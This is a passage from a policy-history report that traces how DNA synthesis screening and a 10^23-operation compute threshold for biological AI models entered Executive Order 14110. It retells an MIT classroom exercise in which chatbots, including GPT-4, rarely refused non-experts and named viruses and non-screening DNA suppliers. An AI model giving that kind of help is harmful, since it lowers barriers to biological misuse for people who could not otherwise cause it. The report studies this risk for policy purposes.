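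They also suggested finding out whether HHS could act without new legislation, through its existing powers or executive action, since an agency may have some discretion over who receives money Congress has already granted. Biden did something very similar eight months later, though he put OSTP in charge and included every agency that funds life-sciences research. Of the proposals published that year, this one is closest to the method in the order.

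It doesn't follow that the drafters had read it. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, gave a simpler explanation in testimony to a Senate subcommittee nine days after the signing (Inglesby 2023, *Avoiding a Cautionary Tale*). He said he understood that the order covered only federally funded buyers because the executive branch had no authority over the others. A White House lawyer who wanted compulsory screening, and knew that only Congress could impose it, would probably have arrived at the funding condition without a think tank's help.

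### How AI entered the argument

People who joined screening to AI in 2023 used two arguments, which call for different remedies.

One argument concerned biological design tools. Most screening software looks for a match with a known dangerous sequence. If an AI tool could design a harmful sequence unlike anything in nature, the software would find no match and let it through. Williams and Kane made this argument in February 2023, citing AlphaFold as a step towards such tools. The remedy was screening that judged a sequence by its function rather than its resemblance to known threats. They warned the government not to pay for research on predicting those functions, because the same knowledge could help an attacker.

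The other argument concerned chatbots, and it drew heavily on a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023), published in June, describes the class. Three groups of three or four students with no scientific training had an hour to find out whether chatbots, including GPT-4, would help a non-expert cause a pandemic. The chatbots named several viruses, explained in general terms that scientists can make viruses from synthetic DNA, and told the students that some DNA companies do not screen. They rarely refused to answer.

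Kevin Esvelt, the MIT biologist who conceived the study, and his co-authors saw DNA orders as the place to stop such a plan. A company that checks its orders can refuse a dangerous one, however good the chatbot's advice. But this works only if every company checks, because a chatbot can help a buyer find one that doesn't. Esvelt and his co-authors therefore asked for universal screening that outsiders could verify, and for the same checks at laboratories that do experiments for paying clients. They also wanted chatbots to be independently tested before release and developers to remove the most dangerous papers from training data.

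The exercise was weak evidence about chatbots, as its organisers acknowledged. They called it a qualitative classroom exercise, not a rigorous experiment, and conceded that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through the whole process. No group worked without a chatbot, so the exercise could not show how much the students would have found with a search engine. The students had also heard experts talk about deliberate pandemics beforehand. Esvelt also had a stake in the remedy through his affiliation with the SecureDNA Foundation, whose screening software would be free for DNA companies to use.

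Even so, the story was memorable, and other groups repeated it within weeks, though not always carefully. The Institute for Progress called the students undergraduates, while Helena, a nonprofit that held a meeting on the subject, called them graduate students. The original paper says only that they were not scientists.

The same month, Jonas Sandbrink, a biosecurity researcher, distinguished the two kinds of AI risk in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023). He thought chatbots might have helped past weapons programmes whose scientists lacked particular knowledge, but he considered it an open question whether current chatbots taught dangerous subjects better than a search engine.

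The order doesn't show which argument persuaded its drafters. Section 4.4(b) attributes the added danger only to AI's "capabilities in this area", a phrase that could refer to chatbots, design tools or both.

### What the groups asked for in 2023

Helena began consulting nearly 100 experts in January 2023. It then brought together senior people from government, industry, universities and think tanks for two and a half days at the Rockefeller Foundation's conference centre in Bellagio, Italy. Mark Dybul, a former head of the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, wrote the resulting chairperson's statement, which Inglesby's testimony dates to July 2023.

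According to Helena's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI*, the statement asked governments to make DNA screening mandatory as "an essential first step". It called for expert working groups to develop screening tools and policies that reached beyond publicly funded laboratories to individuals with benchtop machines. It also asked governments to test screening systems with simulated attacks and to invest in methods that would be harder to evade. Its other recommendations included task forces on AI at the highest levels of government and stricter oversight of research on dangerous pathogens.

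The Institute for Progress sent its views to OSTP, the White House office that would later run the screening scheme. OSTP (2023) had invited comments on a national AI strategy by 7 July, and the institute says it filed on 8 July. In *How AI Can Help Prevent Biosecurity Disasters* (2023), it recommended that a team led or supported by the government test chatbots for dangerous biological abilities before release. It also asked OSTP to consider restricting access to the riskiest design tools, for instance by requiring users to prove their identity and show that their work had undergone a safety review.

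The institute's July comment retold the MIT exercise, including the part about companies that do not screen, but did not ask the government to require screening. It mentioned DNA screening only as something AI could improve. This is odd, because the same institute had published a detailed plan for mandatory screening in February. Staff at OSTP may well have known that plan, but they would not have learned of it from the comment. The institute can therefore claim that its February report anticipated the funding condition and that its July comment reached the right office, although the comment did not mention the condition.

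The evidence for Johns Hopkins has a similar gap. Inglesby told the senators in November that his centre, with other biosecurity experts and industry leaders, had "been calling for" a framework like the one in the order, which would require buyers of synthetic DNA to use companies verified as careful screeners. He gave no date for these calls and cited no document. The centre's *Center for Health Security Faculty Respond to White House* (2023) describes a submission to OSTP that its staff joined on 16 October 2023, two weeks before the signing, but that submission was about the oversight of risky research on pathogens, not about AI.

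His centre was a well-known adviser on biosecurity, so he is probably right that officials had heard the request. His testimony is better evidence of what the centre thought the order lacked. He asked Congress to let HHS extend the rule to every American buyer, regardless of who funded the research, and to check that sellers and buyers complied. He also pointed out that around 60 per cent of the market was outside North America, so a purely American rule would leave other governments to regulate foreign suppliers.

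The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, had promoted screening for longer than most. Since 2019 it had been developing a shared screening tool with the World Economic Forum and DNA companies, and in 2022 it commented on the draft HHS guidance. By May 2023 Jaime Yassif of NTI and Sarah Carter, a policy consultant, had written a report on governing benchtop machines, according to NTI's *Biosecurity Takes the Main Stage at SynBioBeta 2023* (2023). That month Yassif moderated a discussion of screening at an industry conference with 2,000 participants.

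NTI's main report on AI came too late to be a source for the order. NTI launched Carter, Wheeler and colleagues (2023), *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences*, on 30 October, the day Biden signed the order. The report recommended that governments require screening by law, and that many other suppliers, such as contract laboratories and remotely operated "cloud" laboratories, also check their customers. It also called for AI tools that could recognise a dangerous sequence by its function.

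The ideas in Carter and colleagues' paper could have reached the White House earlier by other routes. They interviewed more than 30 experts, and their reviewers included staff of Google DeepMind, the large DNA company Twist Bioscience, and Gryphon Scientific, whose head had briefed officials in April. But nothing published shows that anyone passed a draft to the people writing the order.

### The proposals and the clause compared

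The table compares the main requests with section 4.4(b). Inglesby's testimony came after the signing, so it can't have influenced the order, but it is the fullest statement of what Johns Hopkins wanted.

| Proposal (2023) | Legal duty or funding condition | Customer screening | Benchtop machines | Stress tests of screening | NIST standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and Kane, February | Legal duty, with funding condition as fallback | Yes | Legal controls on sale and use | No | No |
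| Markey's bill, July | Both | Left to HHS | Makers must screen | No | No |
| Helena, July | Legal duty | Only as an option for AI models | New tools and policies | Yes | No |
| Institute for Progress, July | Neither | No | No | No | No |
| Carter and colleagues, October | Legal duty | Yes, by many more suppliers | In NTI's separate report | No | No |
| Inglesby, November | Legal duty for all buyers | Yes | No | No | No |
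| Order, section 4.4(b), October | Funding condition | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes, by Homeland Security | Yes |

Customer screening and the general request that companies check their orders are the weakest evidence of who influenced the clause, because HHS had recommended both since 2010.

Outsiders put more emphasis on benchtop DNA synthesis machines than the order did. Williams and Kane put them first among their five recommendations, "as a matter of urgency", because a laboratory that prints its own DNA doesn't need to buy it from a supplier that could screen the request. After the order was signed, CSET asked whether the framework would cover the machines.

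The order's funding clause contains the phrase "providers or manufacturers", and the second term may refer to makers of benchtop equipment. HHS had just defined a manufacturer, in its guidance of 13 October, as a company that makes and sells such equipment, and Markey's bill used the word in much the same way. If the drafters took both terms from either text, they may have meant the framework to include the machines and worded it badly. OSTP did include the machines six months later.

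The order's provision on stress testing is the one that best matches Helena's proposal. Helena's was the only proposal in the table that asked the government to test screening systems by attacking them, and the order gave that job to Homeland Security. Helena says policymakers, including senior members of Homeland Security, have asked its team to brief them, but it doesn't say when. The match suggests that Helena had some influence, but it isn't strong evidence. Simulated attacks are routine in computer security, and the order also told NIST to write guidelines for red-teaming AI models, so a drafter could easily have applied the same method to DNA screening without Helena's influence.

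The part of the clause that assigns work to NIST probably came from inside the government, since nobody outside seems to have proposed it. Williams and Kane wanted an agreed standard and a way to verify that companies met it, but they would have left enforcement to HHS. The order gave NIST several other jobs, and a White House drafter who needed an agency to develop technical standards would naturally have turned to it.

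The order's vocabulary also suggests that government officials shaped the screening provision. Williams, Kane, Alstott and the senators wrote about "gene synthesis" or "DNA synthesis". The order uses "synthetic nucleic acids", the term HHS adopted in the title of its final guidance after using "synthetic oligonucleotides" for the draft. Scientists use both terms, so this proves little by itself. But the order also directed OSTP to draw on existing government guidance, and OSTP (2024) confirmed that its framework built on the HHS document. The HHS guidance is the only source for the screening scheme that the government has acknowledged.

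### Helena's claim to have influenced the order

Helena writes that the chairperson's statement and related discussions "have influenced U.S. executive orders on AI", along with Senate testimony and reports connected with Britain's AI Safety Summit. This is the most direct claim any of these groups makes. The timing allows it, since Dybul's statement came out three months before the order was signed, and government officials were among the people at Bellagio.

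However, Helena does not name any official who used the statement or say which clause it influenced. The meeting followed the Chatham House rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. Meetings often use this rule so that officials can speak freely, but it means the best evidence for Helena's claim, if any exists, is confidential.

Its claim about Senate testimony is easier to check, and it is correct. Inglesby told the senators that mandatory screening was critical to securing the "digital-to-physical frontier". Dybul's statement had used the same unusual phrase, and Inglesby cited the statement in a footnote. No similar evidence connects Helena with the order, which doesn't contain the phrase.

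In May 2025, less than four months after he revoked Biden's order, President Trump told OSTP to revise or replace the screening framework. His order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), clearly borrows from Biden's. It calls for "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable synthetic nucleic acid procurement screening mechanisms", a phrase taken directly from section 4.4(b), and keeps the condition on federal research funding. By contrast, no 2023 proposal shares a phrase like that with Biden's order.

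Helena may still have had some influence, since officials who spent two days discussing AI and DNA at Bellagio may have left more willing to put screening into an AI order. But they could have drawn the same conclusion from the MIT paper, Casagrande's briefing or Eshoo's letter. The public evidence shows that Helena contributed to the discussion but doesn't prove its claim to have influenced the text.

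### Why credit is hard to assign

By October 2023, almost every set of recommendations on AI and biological weapons included DNA synthesis screening, so it would have been more surprising if the order had left it out. Each group that recommended screening can truthfully say that the government did what it recommended, but the order might have been the same even if any one of them had said nothing. A group would have a better claim to the credit if it alone had asked for an unusual rule and the government had adopted it.

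The groups were also not independent of each other. The Institute for Progress drew on Sandbrink and the MIT exercise, Helena retold the same exercise, and Inglesby cited Helena. Carter and Yassif worked together on both NTI reports. An official who heard the same advice from four organisations may have been hearing conclusions that came partly from one MIT class. The case for screening was sound before any of them mentioned AI, but fewer people had thought it through independently than the number of organisations suggests.

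Screening was also a practical choice for an AI order. The work of screening falls on DNA suppliers and their customers and not necessarily on AI developers, as the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* notes. Officials who feared that regulation would hold back American AI companies therefore had little reason to oppose it. HHS had also just finished three years of technical work on screening. Biosecurity staff who had wanted stronger screening for years may have added their clause because an order was already on its way to the president. No document shows this, but it would explain why the clause reads like biosecurity policy and mentions AI only once, at the start.

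### The letter of June 2026

The funding condition was less than most of these groups had wanted, and they kept asking for a law. In January 2026 ARI reported that American companies still had no legal duty to screen. In recent tests, several had been willing to send fragments of dangerous viruses to home addresses without asking questions, much as a company had done for The Guardian 20 years earlier.

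On 3 June 2026 a large group of scientists, executives and former officials published an open letter calling on legislators to make screening mandatory. The main organisers were two think tanks, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). The signatories listed in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) include Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The protein designer David Baker and Emily Leproust, the head of Twist Bioscience, also signed.

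Many of the people who had pressed for screening in 2023 were also there: Dybul, Inglesby, Esvelt, Sandbrink, Yassif, and Alec Stapp, who runs the Institute for Progress. Christine Wormuth, the president of NTI, was there too. She called mandatory screening "a practical, effective solution".

They wanted the duty to cover synthesis machines as well as orders, as Williams and Kane had proposed in February 2023. They also wanted companies to be required to keep records of what they make, an idea that had not been prominent in the 2023 proposals. With these records, investigators could trace an attacker who had got past screening by ordering harmless-looking pieces from several suppliers.

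The AI executives' signatures on the letter are weak evidence of who shaped the 2023 clause. Screening was not among OpenAI's and Anthropic's main requests to the government that year, and their models were far more capable by 2026. The letter also played down the connection with AI, describing the evidence on present-day danger as "genuinely mixed" and stating that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI".

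It asked Congress to act before the end of the session and suggested that states consider their own requirements in the meantime, based on existing federal and industry guidelines. California's legislature had already passed similar requirements in the bill that Newsom vetoed, reportedly because he feared a conflict with federal law. Congress had still not passed a screening law by June 2026.

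## Where did the computing threshold for biological models come from?

No published explanation has turned up for the order's threshold of 10^23 operations, which applied to models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The threshold is just above the amount of computation used to train the largest version of ESM-2, the best-known American protein model of 2023, and this gives some idea of what the drafters wanted.

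### The missing explanation

*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) states the threshold for biological models without giving a reason. Anthropic, Matheny and Alstott had each publicly proposed a threshold of 10^26 that year, but it applied to all models, and none of them proposed a lower one for biology. The omission is most surprising in Alstott's case, since he had managed biosecurity research and devoted two of his six recommendations to gene synthesis. The Institute for Progress asked OSTP to consider controls on the riskiest biological design tools, but it suggested checking who used them rather than how much computing went into them.

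Officials have not explained where the threshold came from. The Commerce Department repeated the number in its September 2024 Federal Register notice but did not defend it. At the CSIS event that December, Buchanan explained his interest in computing power by talking about general-purpose AI and chip exports to China.

The most detailed study of the clause is *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI models. It appeared in early 2024, too late to have influenced the order, and takes the figure as given. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the reporting thresholds as designed to capture future developments, but doesn't explain why the number is 10^23 rather than 10^22 or 10^24. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler were unsure whether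 computing thresholds made sense for biology at all. They were writing about rules of this kind, so they would probably have cited established research if the figure had come from it.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security is a less likely source. *AI and biosecurity* (2024), a policy paper on its website, recommended that regulators start with biological models trained with very large computing resources, and gave 10^26 operations as an example. The paper came out the year after the order, so opinions at the centre could have changed, but it gives no sign that the centre favoured the order's threshold of 10^23.

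The explanation may be in an unreleased document, such as an early draft of section 4, an agency's comments on it, or the text that RAND reportedly sent to the White House.

### How to work out training compute

Researchers usually estimate training compute with a simple formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is one unit of training data, normally one amino acid in a protein model and often one DNA letter in a DNA model. For each token, the model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Calculating how to correct the parameters takes about twice as many operations, so the total is about six operations per parameter for each token. *C3P* (2026), a paper on bacterial gene regulation, applies this count to several biological models. In its notice, the Commerce Department counted operations the same way, treating a combined multiplication and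 addition as two.

xTrimoPGLM is the easiest example. Researchers at Tsinghua University and BioMap, a Chinese biotechnology company, built this protein model in the first half of 2023 using 768 of Nvidia's A100 chips. According to Epoch AI, it had 100 billion parameters and trained on 1 trillion tokens:

6 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^23

xTrimoPGLM's training compute was six times the threshold. Its developers were still training it in July 2023, so the final total may have been higher.

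The training compute of Meta's ESM-2 is harder to estimate. Its largest version had 15 billion parameters, according to *Endowing protein language models with structural knowledge*, but the number of training tokens is less clear. Its compute can instead be estimated from that of its successor, ESM3. EvolutionaryScale, which former Meta researchers founded to develop ESM3, puts that model's training compute at about 10^24 operations. NVIDIA, an investor in the company, says in *EvolutionaryScale Debuts With ESM3 Generative AI Model for Protein Design* that this was roughly 25 times as much as ESM-2 used, which implies about 4 × 10^22 operations for ESM-2.

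A comparison in the *HyPLM Technical Report* (2026) implies that a smaller version of ESM-2 was trained on about 1 trillion tokens. If the largest version was trained on as many, the formula gives a second estimate of 9 × 10^22. Both estimates are below the threshold, the higher one only just.

The formula has to count every token a model processes, including repeats. For ESM3, which had 98 billion parameters, counting only the 771 billion unique tokens gives 4.5 × 10^23, less than half of the company's own total. The model probably went through its data a little more than twice on average.

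The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California, built the DNA models Evo and Evo 2 with several partners. NVIDIA reports that Evo was trained on 300 billion DNA letters and Evo 2 on 9 trillion. Asimov Press' *Evo 2 Can Design Entire Genomes* puts Evo 2's training compute at about twice ESM3's, which agrees with the formula.

| Model | Year | Parameters | Tokens | Training operations | Compared with 10^23 |
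|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2, largest version | 2022 | 15 billion | Uncertain | 4 to 9 × 10^22 | Below |
| xTrimoPGLM | 2023 | 100 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^23 | 6 times above |
| Evo | 2024 | 7 billion | 300 billion | 1.3 × 10^22 | Below |
| ESM3, largest version | 2024 | 98 billion | 771 billion, not counting repeats | 10^24 | 10 times above |
| Evo 2, largest version | 2025 | 40 billion | 9 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 | 22 times above |

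### What were the drafters trying to catch?

When Biden signed the order, xTrimoPGLM was the only biological model known to have passed the threshold of 10^23 operations. Epoch AI counted more than a dozen others within a factor of ten of it. Epoch AI estimated that the computing power used to train such models had grown eightfold to tenfold each year over the previous six years. At that rate, a developer whose best model had used 10^22 operations would pass the threshold about a year later.

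The drafters therefore seem to have set the threshold to cover the next generation of biological models but almost no existing ones. Officials had said much the same about the general threshold, and the drafters may even have chosen both numbers in the same way, by taking the compute estimates for the leading American model in each field and rounding up to the next power of ten. This method gives 10^26 for GPT-4 and 10^23 for ESM-2.

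This is only an inference, and xTrimoPGLM doesn't fit it well, because its developers had described the model publicly by July 2023. The drafters may not have heard of the model, or they may have thought it irrelevant because an American reporting rule probably wouldn't have applied to its developers in China. The rule the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 covered only American citizens, permanent residents, organisations formed under American law and people in the United States.

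The threshold may also have been based on the amount of available data. Epoch AI estimated that public databases held about 7 billion protein sequences, which at an average of 200 amino acids each makes 1.4 trillion tokens. Training a model with about 12 billion parameters on all of them once would take 10^23 operations. That parameter count is close to the minimum in the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, "at least tens of billions". A drafter could have calculated how much computing it would take to train a model of that size on every known protein, but nothing shows that anyone did, and the match may be a coincidence.

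A fixed ratio between the training compute of biological and general-purpose models is a less convincing explanation for the threshold. Heim and Koessler reported that specialised biological tools generally need about 100 times less training compute than general-purpose models. Applying that ratio to the order's general threshold of 10^26 operations would have given a biological threshold of 10^24, but the order set it at 10^23, which is 1,000 times lower than the general threshold.

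Only a few later models are known to have crossed the threshold. ESM3 did so in 2024, while the order was in force. The Arc Institute released Evo 2 in February 2025, a month after Trump revoked the order, although much of the training had probably taken place before the revocation. In a later analysis for Epoch AI, *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, Villalobos and Atanasov examined a larger set of more than 360 models and found that growth was rapid between 2017 and 2021 but then slowed notably. The drafters could not have known this in 2023, but fewer models were approaching the threshold than the first analysis suggested.

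Many developers also kept building small models. The HyPLM report, from November 2026, lists recent protein models that used between 3 and 21 per cent of the threshold of 10^23 operations. In practice, the threshold separated a few very large models from the rest.

### A narrow threshold in a rule about broad models

The biological threshold fits badly into the rule that contains it, because section 4.2(a) covers only developers of potential dual-use foundation models. xTrimoPGLM, ESM3 and the largest Evo 2 have enough parameters to meet that definition's size requirement, but they were trained on biological data and have little use outside biology.

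Epoch AI read the order as temporarily replacing the definition with the thresholds, so that any biological model above 10^23 operations counted. The words "any model" in section 4.2(b) support this reading. The text could also mean that a model had to both meet the definition and exceed a threshold, but then the biological threshold would have had almost no effect, because a model trained primarily on biological sequences is hardly ever a broad one. Lawyers usually avoid interpretations that make a clause pointless.

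The Commerce Department seems to have noticed the problem. In its 2024 notice, it said the reporting rules were meant for dual-use foundation models that met the technical conditions, and it left biological models to a separate survey. Officials may have decided that biological models did not belong in the same rule, or they may just have wanted to ask the models' developers different questions.

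Biological models would have needed different questions. The order's interim question, about lowering the barrier for non-state actors, makes sense for a chatbot because a beginner can ask it for help. A protein model produces sequences or predictions that take expertise to interpret, so testing it with beginners would reveal little about the danger of a skilled person misusing it.

The word "companies" also fits biological models poorly, because university researchers build many of them and a university is not ordinarily called a company. The drafters knew how to write a broader rule, since the next paragraph, on computing clusters, applies to "companies, individuals, or other organizations or entities". The Commerce Department proposed a broader definition of "company" more than ten months after the order was signed, but its proposed rule left out biological models. University researchers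 reading the order in November 2023 could reasonably have concluded that they had nothing to report.

These problems suggest that someone added the biological threshold to an existing reporting rule. Section 4.2(c), on foreign customers of American cloud companies, gives this idea some support because it repeats the 10^26 figure and the threshold for computing clusters, but not the biological one. The proposals that most resemble the reporting rule, from Matheny and Anthropic, had no biological figure either. Section 4.4 also describes biological models in different words, which may mean that nobody compared the two passages.

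Each of these clues has an innocent explanation. Section 4.2(c) is about hacking, so a biological threshold would have been out of place there. Many people worked on the order, which has more than 100 actions, so inconsistencies were likely even in passages that had been there from the start. A single author in a hurry could also have written all of section 4.2. The most likely explanation is that someone who knew more about biological models than about the order's definitions added the threshold late, but this is an inference from the wording. Only the drafts could confirm it, and they might also show whether that person was a government scientist, a RAND researcher or a developer of such models.

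### Criticism of the figure

The most basic objection is that training compute may be a poor measure of how dangerous a biological model is. Heim and Koessler argued that a computing threshold makes sense only if models become riskier as their training compute increases. There was a good deal of research on how the abilities of general-purpose models grow with compute, but much less on specialised biological tools, for which the quality of the data mattered far more. Heim and Koessler thought a threshold might work better for large language models trained on biological sequences, such as ESM3, but research on those was scarce too.

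A threshold based on computing power can miss small models that pose serious risks. Encode, an AI policy advocacy group, told the Commerce Department that models trained narrowly on biological data could be at least as risky as dual-use foundation models while staying well below the thresholds. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, cited ProteinMPNN and RFdiffusion to NIST as design tools that might help a skilled person make a more harmful agent. Both are small programs that learned mainly from protein structures, so the order's threshold would have missed them because of both their size and their training data.

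The threshold was also low enough for developers to cross without a large company's budget. A hundred H100 chips running at 30 per cent of capacity would perform 10^23 operations in about 39 days, which is within reach of a well-funded university. Heim and Koessler warned that a threshold for a specialised field may be impractical if too many developers can cross it, though few crossed this one.

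Any fixed threshold also becomes less useful as methods improve, a point LawAI's *Comments on the Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* made about computing thresholds in general. Better algorithms let developers get the same performance from fewer operations. Developers can also use distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a large one.

The word "primarily" also meant that a model could train on a lot of biological data without falling under the biological threshold. Epoch AI pointed to Galactica, a language model with 120 billion parameters that used more than 10^23 operations. Its training data included large biological databases but was mostly text, so the biological threshold probably did not apply. A larger model could have avoided both thresholds. A general model trained with 10^25 operations typically processes around 10 trillion tokens. If its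 developer included every known protein sequence, about 1.4 trillion tokens, biology would still make up only about 14 per cent of the data. The model would use a tenth of the operations set by the general threshold and would not count as primarily biological, yet it might be better at biology than a smaller model that had to be reported.

The order also did not explain how to count the computation used for a model built on top of another. DPLM-650M, a protein model listed in the HyPLM report, started from an already trained version of ESM-2. Its own training took 3.9 × 10^20 operations, but the total is 11 times as high if the earlier training counts as well. For a model near the threshold, a difference that large could determine whether its developer had to report it. The order said only that a model "was trained using" a certain quantity of computing power, whereas the European Union's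 AI Act refers to the "cumulative" amount of computation, which includes the earlier training.

Critics suggested replacements. ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, recommended in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024) that thresholds be based on what models can do and that officials adjust them as AI changed. The 2024 paper on the Center for Health Security's website proposed keeping a very high computing threshold for biological models, but adding a lower one for models trained on especially sensitive data that are not widely accessible. The lower threshold would at least have directed attention to the data most useful for making a weapon.

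The main defence of the 10^23 figure is that the drafters meant it to be temporary. It applied only until the Secretary of Commerce set better technical conditions, which the order said to update regularly. It also triggered a report, not a ban or a licence, so the developer of a harmless model would have had to do some paperwork. Developers can estimate training compute before they start, but nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists, and in 2023 the government did not yet have good tests for biological models. Encode accepted part of this argument, calling computing thresholds probably the best available proxy for risk, but wanted the government to modify or replace them as soon as possible.

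This is a reasonable defence of a temporary rule, but it depended on the Commerce Department revising the figure. In September 2024 the department proposed several changes to the threshold for computing clusters, including a higher networking speed, but no change to 10^23. There is no public sign that the department issued the separate survey on biological models before Trump revoked the order four months later.

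## Did protein designers have a say?

Protein designers met White House officials at least once before Biden signed the order, at a meeting in Seattle only five days earlier. The Institute for Protein Design, a University of Washington centre run by the biochemist David Baker, held the meeting on 25 October 2023 to discuss the safe use of AI in protein design. Scientists who worked with proteins or biological AI had several earlier chances to speak to the president's advisers, but there is no public evidence that any of them used those chances to discuss biological weapons or the order.

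### The Seattle meeting

UW Medicine (2023), the university's medical arm, described the meeting in a press release on 31 October. Participants included academics from around the world, companies, philanthropic and government funders of protein research, and specialists in cybersecurity, DNA synthesis and emergency response. The only participating government body named in the release is OSTP, the office the order put in charge of DNA screening.

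Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the National Security Council, was there too. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, recalled in *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025), an article in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, that McKelvey met him, Baker and another Microsoft scientist at the event. McKelvey's job makes him one of the people most likely to have worked on the biological clauses, though there is no published record that he did. The designers therefore had access to both White House offices that probably knew most about section 4.4.

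By then it was very late to change the order. Biden went through it with his aides the next day and signed it four days later. An official who heard a good argument in Seattle might still have corrected a phrase, but would have struggled to add a reporting threshold or a new study, because other agencies would have expected to see such additions first.

The designers and officials may have been in touch before the meeting. Organisers usually invite government guests weeks ahead, and the institute said afterwards that it was committed to "maintaining" open communication with the agencies responsible for AI safety. "Maintaining" could mean it was already talking to them, or it could be standard press-release language.

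UW Medicine published its account the day after the signing, when it had good reason to mention any help its scientists had given. The account quoted the order and supported DNA screening, but its only link between the summit and the order was that the White House had issued the order "days after the summit". Helena, whose meeting in Italy officials had also attended, claimed much more credit.

Nothing comparable has come to light for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, an American association for the field, or for the start-ups that build biological AI models. Any of them, or Baker's institute, could have answered OSTP's 2023 request for information, but no such comment has surfaced.

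Google and Meta are a partial exception, because both signed the July commitments and had built influential protein models, AlphaFold and ESM-2. Their policy staff were in contact with the White House that summer and could have consulted the colleagues who built those models. But the commitments did not mention models trained on biological data.

### The president's science advisers

Protein designers' most obvious official route to influence was the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of outside scientists and executives. Frances Arnold, a Nobel laureate and protein engineer at the California Institute of Technology, was one of its three leaders. Another was Arati Prabhakar, who also ran OSTP and attended Bruce Reed's regular meetings on AI.

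The council met Biden on 4 April 2023 to discuss AI, with Arnold present. In his opening remarks, published as Biden (2023), *Remarks in a Meeting With the President's Council of Advisers*, he listed national security among the risks and mentioned biology only in saying that AI could help deal with disease. When a reporter asked whether AI was dangerous, he said, "It could be." The published remarks do not include the discussion that followed.

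On 19 May the council held a public session called "AI Enabling Science", which Arnold moderated. The minutes, PCAST's *Public Meeting of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2023), summarise two talks about biological models. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that AlphaFold had predicted the structures of all 200 million known proteins. Anima Anandkumar, of the California Institute of Technology and the chip company NVIDIA, described a language model her team had trained on all known viral and bacterial genomes. After further training on coronavirus variants from the first year of the pandemic, the model predicted later ones, including delta and omicron, and generated others that had not yet appeared.

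Anandkumar's generative model was trained mainly on biological sequences, many of them from pathogens, and section 4 later covered models of this kind. The president's science council heard about it five months before the order, although Prabhakar missed the session because she was at a G7 meeting in Japan. Anandkumar presented the model as a way to help develop vaccines and drugs. Hassabis said that scientists needed to use AI responsibly, but the minutes contain nothing about weapons.

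However, the minutes leave out the questions that followed the talks, when a worry about misuse would most naturally have come up. PCAST streamed the session live, so a recording may show whether one did.

That month the council also set up a working group on generative AI, and PCAST (2023) invited the public to send it suggestions. The group's subject included scientific models for tasks "such as protein design", according to *PCAST Working Group on Generative AI Invites Public Input*, a forum post about the announcement. A protein designer could therefore have emailed suggestions to the White House. But the group accepted comments until 31 December, as COSSA's *PCAST Discusses AI Implications* reported, so it can't have been collecting them mainly for an order that Biden signed in October.

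Arnold was not in this working group. PCAST's *Supercharging Research* (2024), a presentation of the group's results, lists ten members, including Horvitz. It also lists several people from outside the council, presumably because the group had consulted them. One of them is Ben Buchanan, who coordinated the administration's AI policy. This connects the council with someone close to the order, but the presentation dates from April 2024, so their conversations could have taken place after the signing.

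Biden also heard from scientists outside the council when he met eight AI experts in San Francisco on 20 June. The press reports collected in the White House's *President Biden Convenes Leading AI Experts and Researchers* (2023) name one prominent biologist among them, Jennifer Doudna, known for her work on genome editing, but no protein designers. The coverage mentions bias, disinformation, jobs and national security, but not biological weapons. Reporters had to leave before the discussion, so they couldn't know everything that came up.

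The council's last meeting with Biden before the order was on 27 September, also in San Francisco. This time he mentioned the order, at least in outline, telling the members, "This fall, I'm going to take executive action" (Biden 2023, *Remarks Prior to a Meeting With the President's Council of Advisers*).

Arnold seems to have missed the event with Biden. Her name is not on the White House list of participants in Collins (2023), *Pool Reports of September 27, 2023*. Collins, the reporter covering the event, counted 14 people at the table with Biden, which matches the number of names on the list. Horvitz is on the list. Reed, who was leading the work on the order, was travelling with Biden that day but is not listed either.

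According to PCAST's short summary of the private discussion, the members talked about patient safety, then told Biden how AI could predict extreme weather, design new materials and help explain the origins of the universe. The summary does not mention proteins or biosecurity. This is only moderate evidence that they didn't discuss biological weapons, because a public summary might well omit that.

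The work the order gave the council fits the summary, though. The order assigned PCAST a report on how AI could help research on major global problems, and gave the study of AI and biosecurity to the National Academies. When the council discussed its report on 23 April 2024, Horvitz said that OSTP, the NSC and NIST would be "weighing in" on new screening tools for DNA synthesis, according to PCAST's minutes. He was evidently describing other people's work. OSTP published its screening framework six days later.

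If anyone on the council told the White House about the designers' concerns, it was more likely Horvitz than Arnold. He met with Biden in September and with Baker and McKelvey four weeks later. But there is no published account of him raising protein design with officials before the Seattle meeting.

### Who named biological design tools?

Officials could also have learned about protein models without meeting anyone who built them. In June 2023, Jonas Sandbrink, then a doctoral researcher at Oxford, gave the best-known definition of biological design tools. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* defined them as tools trained on biological data that can help design new proteins or other biological agents. His examples included ProteinMPNN and RFdiffusion, both from Baker's laboratory, and ProGen2, from the software company Salesforce. He also included language models trained on genetic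 sequences, because they mostly produce sequences rather than advice.

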